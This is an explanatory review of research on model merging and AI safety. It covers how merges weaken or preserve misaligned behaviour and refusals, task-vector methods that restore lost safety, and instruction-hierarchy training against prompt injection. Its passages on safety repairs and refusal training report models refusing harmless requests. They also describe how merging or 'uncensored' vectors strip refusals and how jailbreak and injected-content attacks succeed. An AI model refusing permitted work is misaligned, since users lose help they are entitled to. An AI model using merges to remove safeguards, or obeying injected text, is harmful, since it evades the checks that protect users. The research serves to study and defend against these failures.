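| 10% | 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 30% | 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

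With a misaligned partner, the linear prediction is 100% at every mixing ratio, and the results are fairly close to that. With a benign partner, the behaviour fades much faster than the weight change behind it. At an equal mix, half of the weight change remains but almost none of the behaviour does. Many layers of calculation lie between a weight and an answer, so a weakened change may no longer be enough to produce the harmful answer.

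This can happen even when the benign adapter does not oppose the misbehaviour. Zhou and Rodolà also mixed in random adapters of the same size. When these made up a quarter of the merge, between 36% and 87% of the broad misbehaviour remained, depending on the core and on which bad advice the adapter had learned. That range is too wide to predict retention from the coefficient alone.

The effect of a merge also depends on the size of the other adapter. When Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters without first matching their sizes, one trained for document retrieval removed all the misbehaviour at a coefficient of only 10%. Operators do not usually match sizes before a merge, so a small coefficient does not guarantee a small effect.

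Merging methods designed to reduce interference did not preserve the broad misbehaviour better than plain linear merging. With a benign partner at 10%, linear merging kept 85% of it on Qwen and TIES kept 48%. DARE kept about as much as linear merging. So although TIES preserves task skills, it may not preserve other behaviour.

Zhou and Rodolà tracked misbehaviour and merged only adapters, so their results may not apply to safety properties such as refusals. If refusals fade the same way, an equal merge could remove a refusal habit that only one of the two parents has, while a habit that both have would mostly survive. But they may not, because developers train refusals directly, whereas the broad misbehaviour was a side effect of training on bad advice. Merging whole models also changes parts of the network that adapters don't change.

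### When the harm outlasts its warning sign

The misaligned adapters also carry the narrow behaviour they were trained for, such as bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà found that merging usually weakened the broad misbehaviour first, even though it scales both behaviours' weights by the same factor. With 40% of a benign adapter mixed in, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 10% of its broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. Across the four adapters and seven mixing levels, the narrow behaviour lasted significantly longer in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misbehaviour in none.

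The narrow behaviour probably survives merging better than the broad misbehaviour because it is stored more redundantly in the weights. In a separate test, Zhou and Rodolà kept a random 60% of an adapter's entries and set the rest to zero, without mixing in anything else. About 30% of the narrow behaviour survived on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad misbehaviour never exceeded about 10%.

This can mislead an auditor. Suppose the wholesaler merges in a downloaded adapter that makes a model give dangerous advice about mixing chemicals and behave rudely and deceptively in general. The rudeness and deception would be easy to spot, but they might disappear in the merge while some of the dangerous advice remains. The merged model would then pass tests of general conversation while still being unsafe on the one subject the wholesaler's customers ask about.

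Removing small weight changes would not solve the problem. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the medical adapter's entries on Qwen, 74% of the broad misbehaviour and 86% of the narrow behaviour survived. When a random quarter was kept instead, almost none of either survived.

### Abilities that no merge can create

Some abilities appear only when one model trains on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. One parent oracle had learned to classify activations, and the other had learned to answer questions about the system prompt behind them. A third oracle had trained on both tasks.

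The oracles had to find a secret word that another model had learned to hide, a task none of them had trained on. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, whatever the method or coefficients. The best merge reached 84% of the joint oracle's performance on classification but only 53% on finding the word.

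A merge can only produce weighted sums of its parents' changes. Zhou and Rodolà calculated the weighted sum closest to the joint oracle, and it reproduced 37% of the joint adapter's squared size. Letting the coefficients vary across parts of the network raised this to 40%. No choice of coefficients could have supplied the missing part, because neither parent contained it. That part scored 0% on its own, but gradually adding it back raised the score from 9.7% to 23.7%.

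A safety property could have the same structure, though Zhou and Rodolà did not test one. For example, one of the wholesaler's models might be good at identifying which chemicals are dangerous together, and another at interpreting a customer's order history. Detecting that three harmless orders together contain the ingredients for poison gas takes both skills, and merging the two models might not produce that ability. The developer would need to train a single model on examples of such orders.

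### Refusal without recognition

When safety training produces both refusals and harm recognition, merging can keep one and lose the other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-step scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They merged the two copies with equal weights in four ways, including SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line.

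| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Counting the starting model's score as zero, the merges retained 88–95% of the refusal training but at most 16% of the harm grading. They also inherited the refusing model's excess caution, refusing roughly a fifth to a quarter of harmless prompts. All four merges would have passed a test that counted only refused jailbreaks.

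Only one parent had the refusal training, so merging should have halved its weight, and Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that the behaviour could have vanished. It probably survived because the refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the grading one in every layer, whereas Zhou and Rodolà had matched the sizes. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.011), so opposing directions do not explain the loss. TIES made the imbalance worse because it favours large changes. Where the two vectors disagreed about whether to raise or lower a weight, TIES followed the refusal vector 73.5% of the time.

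The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The new model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks before merging and 58.8% after a linear merge, a retention of about 62%. Harm grading still reached only 10.5%, so the difference in the amount of training data cannot fully explain the loss of grading.

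In the rerun, DARE-TIES favoured grading over refusal, the reverse of its earlier result. The merged model graded 20.0% of prompts correctly, the best of any merge, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, about as many as the starting model. This suggests that vector size affects which behaviour the merge preserves, but the smaller dataset also produced a weaker refusing model. Choudhary and colleagues propose scaling the original vectors to the same size before merging, which would separate the two effects.

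Random guessing on the four-step grading scale would get about 25% right, so a starting model that scores 0.3% is probably not answering with a grade at all. The merged models may likewise have stopped answering with grades while still representing harm internally. A probe could show whether harmfulness is still readable from their activations, as it can be after benign fine-tuning.

Either way, the merged model can no longer grade how dangerous a request is. An operator who relies on the core's grades, for example to decide which orders a human should review, would lose them in this kind of merge. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the loss. Each merged model kept 49–65% of the attention heads (the units that pass information between words) that the grading model needed, but none could grade reliably.

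### Merging an aligned model with an unaligned one

Developers sometimes merge a post-trained model with its pretrained core. Post-training makes models overconfident, and mixing some of the pretrained weights back in can correct this. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that such merges could also score higher on knowledge tests than either original model. They then tested safety across the full range of mixing proportions, using ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and WMDP, the exam on hazardous knowledge.

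| Share of post-trained weights | Gemma-3-12B, safe on ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, safe on ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| 0% | 43.2% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 60.8% |

Only the post-trained parent model had learned to avoid toxic output. Replacing a tenth of its weights with those from before post-training left about 35% of that learning in Gemma and none in Qwen. Hazardous knowledge barely changed because both parents had it from pretraining. A merge can therefore remove most of a learned disposition while leaving knowledge from pretraining intact.

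By the same arithmetic, if a core never learned a dangerous subject, a merge of its descendants should also lack that knowledge, provided none of them has learned the subject since. If one parent has learned it, the merged model could gain some of that knowledge. The sweep did not test this because neither of its cores had such a gap.

General tests would not have shown the drop in safety. At 90%, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as before (76.2% against 77.1%) and did slightly better on a broad knowledge exam (41.4% against 39.8%). A developer choosing a merge by these scores could easily pick that one.

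Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that such merges add no new risk to the world, because anyone can already download the pretrained model, which they treat as a safety floor. Qwen's merges scored up to 2.5 points below that floor on ToxiGen, though a difference this small may be noise. The argument also does little to reassure an operator who switches customers from the post-trained model to the merged one.

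*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) had already found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe.

### Merges that did no harm

Adding a skill to an aligned model can leave its refusals intact. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added either a mathematics task vector or the task vector of an "uncensored" model to three aligned cores. They used four merging methods and five strengths, then sent each merged model the same 400 harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labeled it harmful.

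| Core | Harmful answers before merging | With mathematics added | With the uncensored vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | Below 20%, lowest 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | Below 17%, lowest 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

Merging in a mathematics model did not make Qwen or Llama less safe at any strength. The apparent improvement comes mostly from how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is more cautious to treat those results as no change.

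The recipe explains much of the difference from the harmful merges. Ma and colleagues started from the aligned model and added only what mathematics training had changed, so the refusals were in the core and kept their full weight. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mixed in a parent without safety training, which reduced the weight of everything post-training had added. The four methods' results here were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. Each merge had only one task vector, so there was no second vector for it to interfere with.

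The content of the vector matters too. Ma and colleagues estimated the directions that refusals depend on by comparing each core with a public copy whose refusals had been removed. Only about 0.1% of the mathematics vector lay along those directions, compared with 99% of the uncensored vector. The second figure is high partly because the uncensored vector came from the same kind of refusal removal as the public copies.

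Low overlap does not guarantee safety, however. A general instruction-following vector with an overlap of 3.4% raised Qwen's harmful answers from 20% to 28%. Merging in another uncensored model, which had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, raised harmful answers to 47%, even though its overlap was only 0.1%. Training can weaken refusals by changing weights outside the directions that the comparison picked out, so v in the arithmetic is not a single direction that someone can measure once.

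The core's own alignment also matters, as the Mistral results show. Mistral answered nearly half the requests before any merge, and even merging in mathematics made it less safe. Harmless adapter training had a similar effect on this core in the SaLoRA tests. A core's weak tendency to refuse still has a coefficient of one in the merge, but small changes may be enough to make the model answer.

Merging can also work when each parent has a different kind of alignment training. Yang and colleagues trained separate models to be helpful, honest and harmless, starting from the same model, and compared merging them with training one model on all the data. Their merging method, which scales down unusual weight changes, did 2–5% better than mixing the data. They attribute these changes to noise in the training preferences, which became more of a problem as the number of merged models rose from three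 to twelve. In experiments by He and colleagues, joint training usually gave better results within the trained areas when the tasks did not conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict at times, which may be why merging did better for Yang and colleagues.

A merged model can score well on average and still lose some of a specialist's refusals. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) gives examples of appropriate refusals that a specialist made and the merged model did not. It also proposes a more direct measure, the share of a specialist's correct answers that the merged model still gets right. With this measure, evaluators could detect a merge that gains refusals on some requests and loses them on others, even if the total number of refusals stays the same.

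Some researchers use merging to repair safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialist models safer by mixing in an alignment vector. But any merged model needs its own safety test. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that refuse harmful requests on their own can answer them once merged.

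## Restoring safety with task vectors

An operator who finds that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals can repair the weights directly instead of retraining the model. The repair uses a safety vector, which is the weights of an aligned model minus those of a less aligned version of it. Adding this vector to the fine-tuned model should restore some of the lost safety. This requires access to the weights, so customers of a hosted model have to leave it to the provider.

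The idea goes back to 2022, when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxicity task vector from GPT-2. The same arithmetic can also remove safety from a model.

### The repair equation

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to refusals in a method called RESTA. They describe the damage from fine-tuning as

θ(fine-tuned) = θ(aligned) + δ(task) − λ·δ(safe)

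where δ(task) is the useful change, δ(safe) is the safety vector, and λ is the amount of safety lost. The repair adds the safety vector back with a coefficient γ:

θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γ·δ(safe) = θ(aligned) + δ(task) − (λ − γ)·δ(safe)

If λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the damage shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2. If γ is larger than λ, the repaired model has more of the safety change than the aligned model did, which may make it refuse too much. The operator can't determine λ from the weights, so they have to choose γ by testing.

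Bhardwaj and colleagues computed δ(safe) as the difference in weights between the aligned model and a copy whose refusals they had weakened by further training. Both versions were about equally helpful, so the difference mostly reflected safety. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the aligned ones would have mixed helpfulness with safety, because post-training also teaches a model to be helpful.

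Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on five harmless datasets, and each resulting model was repaired with a safety vector at γ = 0.5. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions and rated 2.2% of the original model's answers unsafe. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate to 33.6%, and the repair lowered it to 13.2%, reversing about 65% of the increase. After full fine-tuning, the repair lowered the rate from 22.2% to 4.7%, reversing about 87% of the increase. Some of the test questions had also been used to produce the safety vector, but the repair also lowered the rate on a separate set of questions, from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA fine-tuning.

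The repair left the LoRA mathematics model's score unchanged at 26.4%. The LoRA coding model solved 19 of 164 test problems before fine-tuning, 26 after it, and 24 after the repair. The repair therefore reduced the gain from fine-tuning from seven problems to five.

### Choosing the coefficient

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a model tuned on Chinese instructions. As γ rose to 1, the model became about as safe as the original Llama-2, and its task score hardly changed.

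Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, found a much narrower useful range. They set the coefficient according to the relative sizes of the two vectors:

coefficient = β · ‖δ(task)‖ / ‖δ(safe)‖

With β = 0.1, the scaled safety vector is a tenth as large as the task vector. Increasing β on a coding model reduced the share of unsafe answers until β reached about 0.12. Beyond that, adding more of the safety vector made the model less safe again, and coding scores fell throughout. The model was safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reference for acceptable risk, only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14.

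Neither experiment measured how often the model refused harmless requests as the coefficient rose. The nearest evidence is Gudipudi and colleagues' stacking test, where the weight that made the safety adapter effective also caused the model to refuse harmless prompts.

A simpler repair needs no safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. If a is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, the equation above gives

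θ(merged) = θ(aligned) + a·δ(task) − a·λ·δ(safe)

so the merge shrinks the new skill and the damage by the same factor. Even so, across three models and four tasks, it often brought the success rate of harmful requests close to the aligned model's while keeping or improving task performance. As in the merging experiments with misaligned adapters, behaviour did not change in proportion to the weights. Farn and colleagues' merge also restored much of the instruction-following ability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost in fine-tuning.

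### Repairing only part of the model

Other teams had less success with RESTA. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried it on a Llama-2 model whose score on medical questions had risen from 55.2% to 72.6% with fine-tuning. RESTA lowered the score to 57.1%, leaving about 11% of the gain. The team had to build the safety vector from different data because the original data were unavailable. In tests by Wu and colleagues, RESTA raised a medical model's rate of unsafe answers from 8.3% to 23.3% and left a Mistral model's rate almost unchanged. Later methods try to avoid such side effects by changing less of the model.

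SafeMERGE changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It finds them with Safe LoRA's directional test. Where an adapter's update fails the test, the method replaces it with

a·ΔW(task) + (1 − a)·ΔW(safe)

ΔW(safe) comes from a second adapter that the team trained on safe replies to harmful prompts. The best values of a were about 0.7 to 0.8, so the task adapter still dominated. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method changed 29 of the 64 adapted matrices.

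Djuhera and colleagues got much better results when they chose layers by the direction of the weight change rather than its size. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing by size lowered the mathematics score from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of answers to harmful requests were still unsafe. Choosing by direction gave a mathematics score of 78.5%, with 8.8% of answers unsafe. They identified good settings using the same mathematics and safety tests as in their main results, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

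In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repair every layer but add only part of the safety vector. They ran 128 harmful prompts with safe replies through the aligned model and recorded each layer's output. A matrix P projects the safety vector δ(safe) onto the strongest directions in that output, and the repair adds α·P·δ(safe) to the fine-tuned weights. The number of directions kept in each layer depends on how widely that layer's output is spread across directions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the discarded part of the vector mostly suppresses general ability.

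Wu and colleagues designed EnchTable to produce a cleaner safety vector from the start. When they train the less aligned copy, they replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, because earlier research found that such training keeps different tasks' weight changes from interfering. They then multiply each layer's share of the vector by e^(−s), where s measures that share's overlap with the task vector, so layers with more overlap receive less of the repair.

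Both linear training and scaling were necessary on the coding model. With linear training but no scaling, 80.6% of its answers were still unsafe and its coding score was identical to the unrepaired model's, probably because the raw vector was too small to have any effect. With scaling but ordinary training, 63.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 2.9% when both steps were used.

In November 2026, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, proposed SPECTRA, which takes its correction from activations instead of a difference in weights. They calculate a steering vector r as the aligned model's average activations on harmful prompts minus those on harmless ones. They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

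W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W

where Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + βr, with β = α·rᵀΠh. On a harmful prompt, β should be large and push the model towards refusing. On a harmless one, it should be close to zero. The system therefore needs no separate classifier to switch the correction on. But the correction amplifies a signal that the model still produces, so it would do little for a model that had lost the signal entirely.

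The aligned model's steering vector worked better than one calculated from the fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test on a medical Llama-2 model, run without the low-rank restriction, an attack that searches for character strings to get past refusals succeeded 31% of the time before the repair. The rate fell to 25% with the fine-tuned model's vector and to 4% with the aligned model's.

The table shows two results for each method.

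| Method | Core | Task | Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | Unsafe answers after repair | Task score after fine-tuning | Task score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 31.1% | 10.5% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| RESTA | Llama-2-7B | Coding | 46.4% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| SafeMERGE | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| SafeMERGE | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
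| LSSF | Llama-3.1-8B | Sorting news | 88% | 0% | 86% | 85% |
| LSSF | Qwen2.5-7B | Sorting news | 81% | 7% | 91% | 92% |
| EnchTable | Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 47.1% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| EnchTable | Llama-3-8B | Coding | 80.2% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 64.4% |
| SPECTRA | Llama-2-7B | Medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| SPECTRA | Gemma-2-9B | Finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 68.0% | 66.7% |

The studies used different harmful requests and judges, so the table does not rank the methods. The LSSF figures are the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and they start high partly because the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. The EnchTable figures come from a version that edits only the middle feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

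SPECTRA did less well on some other models. On a Llama-2 model tuned for finance, unsafe answers to finance questions fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and the character-string attack still worked 47% of the time, down from 62%.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A repair can pass all the tests in the table and still make a model refuse ordinary questions. Chhabra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 harmless instructions. Across five models, SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while SafeMERGE raised it by 15.0 (range 11.2 to 19.1). For the cleaning wholesaler, a 15-point increase would mean refusing roughly one more ordinary question in every seven.

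Djuhera and colleagues tested general knowledge and instruction following after the repair and found almost no loss, but such tests can miss new refusals of everyday requests. The 15-point figure comes from the designers of a competing method, who applied SafeMERGE to models that Djuhera and colleagues had not tested. Different settings might lower the figure.

SPECTRA had other drawbacks. The finance version of Gemma-2-9B, whose safety improved the most, dropped from 91% to 86% on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the strength and rank of the correction separately for each model, so an operator would have to repeat that work after each round of fine-tuning.

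### Transfer to related models and other languages

Wu and colleagues designed EnchTable so that one safety vector could repair many models. They estimated a vector with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it to three models that other developers had trained from Llama-3-8B for coding, mathematics and medicine. The feed-forward version reduced the unsafe rate to 2% or less in all three. They did not need the developers' training data, but they needed the pretrained weights to calculate each task vector.

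The vector works only within one architecture. Wu and colleagues estimated new vectors for other model families. These cut unsafe answers from 32.4% to 5.4% on a Qwen2.5 coding model and from 64.8% to 15.0% on a Mistral model. An operator who replaces a Llama core with a Qwen core would have to estimate a new vector and test the repair again.

Safety vectors also partly transfer between languages. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated theirs from English questions, then tested the repaired models on translations. For two LoRA models, the repair reduced the average unsafe rate on Chinese questions from 55.1% to 37.8%. The original Llama-2's rate was 15.3%, so the repair recovered about 44% of the lost safety in Chinese, compared with 63% in English. For two fully fine-tuned models, it recovered about 61% in Vietnamese and 79% in English. A company that tested the repair only in English would overestimate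 its effect in other languages.

*Chat Vector* (2024), which Farn and colleagues cite, uses weight arithmetic to give models instruction following and alignment in languages other than the original one.

### Is safety linearly separable?

These repairs work best if safety and other abilities can be changed independently. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (May 2025) on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no separate region for safety.

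Ponkshe and colleagues calculated the difference between each aligned model and its pretrained version and identified the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and measured how much of each update lay along those directions. The share was about the same for both updates, and no larger than for random directions. Yet the part of an update along the alignment directions had an unusually strong effect on behaviour, improving mathematics after mathematics training and increasing harm after harmful training. They conclude that these directions are important for learning in general.

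Next, they trained models on mathematics data mixed with 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm by removing the alignment directions from the update. Removing them lowered both mathematics scores and harmfulness. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training had raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and a harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Halfway through the range of directions tested, accuracy had fallen back to 75%, but harmfulness was still 1.60.

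They also compared the main directions of different updates, and those from harmful and mathematics training overlapped the most. If safety had its own region, the largest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful training, because both change safety. Similarly, in the models' activations, harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with mathematics prompts than with other harmful prompts.

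This evidence is a bigger problem for methods that filter an update through a safety subspace, such as Safe LoRA, than for adding a safety vector. Suppose safety training changes two weights by (1, 1) and mathematics training changes them by (1, −1). Both changes lie in the same plane, so filtering by that plane either removes both or keeps both. But an operator can still add (1, 1) without adding any of the mathematics change. Ponkshe and colleagues measured shared subspaces and did not test adding a safety vector to a damaged model.

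SafeMERGE uses a safety subspace to choose which layers to repair, but repairs them with a separately trained adapter. Its good results could come mostly from the adapter. Repairing the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much the subspace contributes.

The LSSF results challenge Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on one test from 81% to 92% but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3% to 20.0%. When they added only the low-rank part of that change to the original model, the refusal rate was again 92%, and the reasoning score was 68.5%. They take this as evidence that the safety directions are independent of general ability.

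However, the low-rank part is also a smaller change than the full vector, and a smaller change might do less damage whatever its direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared their subspaces with random projections of the same rank, and the same test here would distinguish between the two explanations. Both results could also be correct, because the two studies found their subspaces differently. Zhou and colleagues used the model's activations on harmful prompts, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used the main directions of the weight change.

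*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) separates behaviours by comparing several task vectors. It treats directions found in all the vectors as shared, and the rest of each vector as unique to its task. Subtracting only the unique part of a toxicity vector reduced toxic output by 47% while preserving performance on general knowledge tests. The unique part depends on which other vectors are compared, so the method can separate toxicity from the chosen tasks, but not necessarily from everything else the model has learned.

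## Writing safety rules in the system prompt

A developer can also write a safety rule as text in the system prompt, without changing the weights. The operator can read the rule, change it in a minute and reuse it with another model. But the core receives the rule in the same stream of text as the customer's messages and any web pages it looks up, so somebody has to train it to treat some of that text as more authoritative than the rest.

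### The order of authority

Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI's current version has four levels:

system > developer > user > tool

The system message comes from the company that provides the model, the developer message from the company that builds on it, and the user message from the person in the conversation. Tool messages contain whatever a search engine or other program returns, and they rank lowest because anyone may have written that content. On an OpenAI model, the cleaning wholesaler's system prompt would count as a developer message, one level below OpenAI's text.

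A lower-ranked instruction counts only if it is compatible with the instructions above it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this with sets. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant has only four possible replies to a new customer. It can (1) take the order in English, (2) take it in Spanish, (3) ask for a business registration number in English, or (4) ask for the number in Spanish. OpenAI's system message allows all four. The wholesaler's rule against selling to unregistered buyers leaves replies 3 and 4. The customer asks for replies in Spanish, which allows 2 and 4, so only 4 remains. The assistant then looks up a supplier's web page containing the line "confirm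 all orders immediately", which would allow only 1 and 2. Both are already ruled out, so the line has no effect, and the assistant asks for the number in Spanish.

The formula needs a separate set for each instruction. If the customer asks for Spanish and an exception to the registration rule in the same message, the message as a whole allows only reply 2. Treating the message as one set would discard the harmless request for Spanish along with the exception.

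### Training a model to follow the order

The formula describes how the model should behave, but nothing in the network computes these sets. Explaining the hierarchy in the prompt doesn't help much either. *IHEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow the hierarchy, added a paragraph that spelled out the ranking and found no noticeable improvement in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B or Mistral Large.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the ranking into GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, a slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. In one example quoted in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the instruction is to answer only "Yes" or "No". The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects a wrong choice between instructions rather than a lack of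 skill.

During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the lower-ranked message. It tests each draft on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward if its reply still satisfies the higher-ranked instruction.

A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing everything. Some tasks therefore include a request that only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. One example is a request for a password that the higher-ranked text marks as not confidential. When the team left these tasks out, the average helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

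| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After hierarchy training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For the unsafe-behaviour test, Guo and colleagues wrote a policy for each category of disallowed content and put it in the system prompt. The retrained model applied the same policies more reliably, although most of its training tasks concerned simple constraints such as required words, output formats and secrets. Training did not improve the score for conflicts between system and developer messages, which stayed at 0.86. Chat quality fell slightly, which an operator would notice in ordinary use.

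Newer OpenAI models score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.99% robustness on instruction-hierarchy tests. For attacks hidden in third-party content, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one attack in 480 still succeeds. These figures are not comparable with the 94.1% average because the tests are different. OpenAI generated the newer attacks with an automated attacker and also uses that approach in training, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

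### Three ways to break a rule

A rule can also fail without an attack, for instance because a long conversation separates it from the request it should govern. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied this in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, using conversations in which the user's last message conflicts with the system prompt. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and that message. When a reply broke the rule, a language model read the reply's written reasoning and identified the first step that went wrong.

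| Failure | What goes wrong | Example for the rule on registered businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the rule | The reasoning omits or misstates it | The assistant considers stock and price but never registration |
| Ranking it wrongly | The reasoning includes both instructions but resolves the conflict wrongly | The assistant decides that the customer's urgent request comes first |
| Answering wrongly | The reasoning reaches the right decision but the reply does not follow it | The assistant concludes that it must ask for a number, then places the order |

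Longer conversations generally led to more violations, especially of rules about format and wording. Without inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked such rules wrongly, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly missed them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke safety rules, it had usually reasoned correctly and then answered wrongly. In one example, the model's reasoning included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the answer, but the answer contained the code. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so these failure labels are approximate.

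In a separate test, distance strongly affected whether Gemma-4-31B-IT followed a system prompt that allowed only English. When the user finally asked for a reply in French, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. The rule was still available to the model even when it didn't control the answer, because the model was almost always right when Kariyappa and Suh asked it whether the request conflicted with the rules or whether its reply had broken them.

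The right fix depends on which step failed. If the model misses a rule, repeating it later in the conversation can help. A general reminder after the conflicting message sharply reduced violations of format and wording rules, though it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable to attackers who adapted to its replies. If the model ranks rules wrongly, it probably needs further training. If it reasons correctly but still answers wrongly, something has to check the answer. Having the model review and correct its own drafts cut violations of format and wording rules by 81–99% across three models, but raised the median response time by 48%.

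### One safety prompt, five models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured how often models answer medical questions when they should ask for more information, decline or send the patient to a doctor. Their comparison of a baseline prompt with one that encouraged these safer responses tests how much a safety prompt can achieve in different models.

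One test used questions from the MedQA medical exam with the correct option removed. The models could decline to choose, so picking any option counted as a failure. The others used 861 realistic health conversations and 191 questions physicians wrote to provoke unsafe advice. The table shows failure rates.

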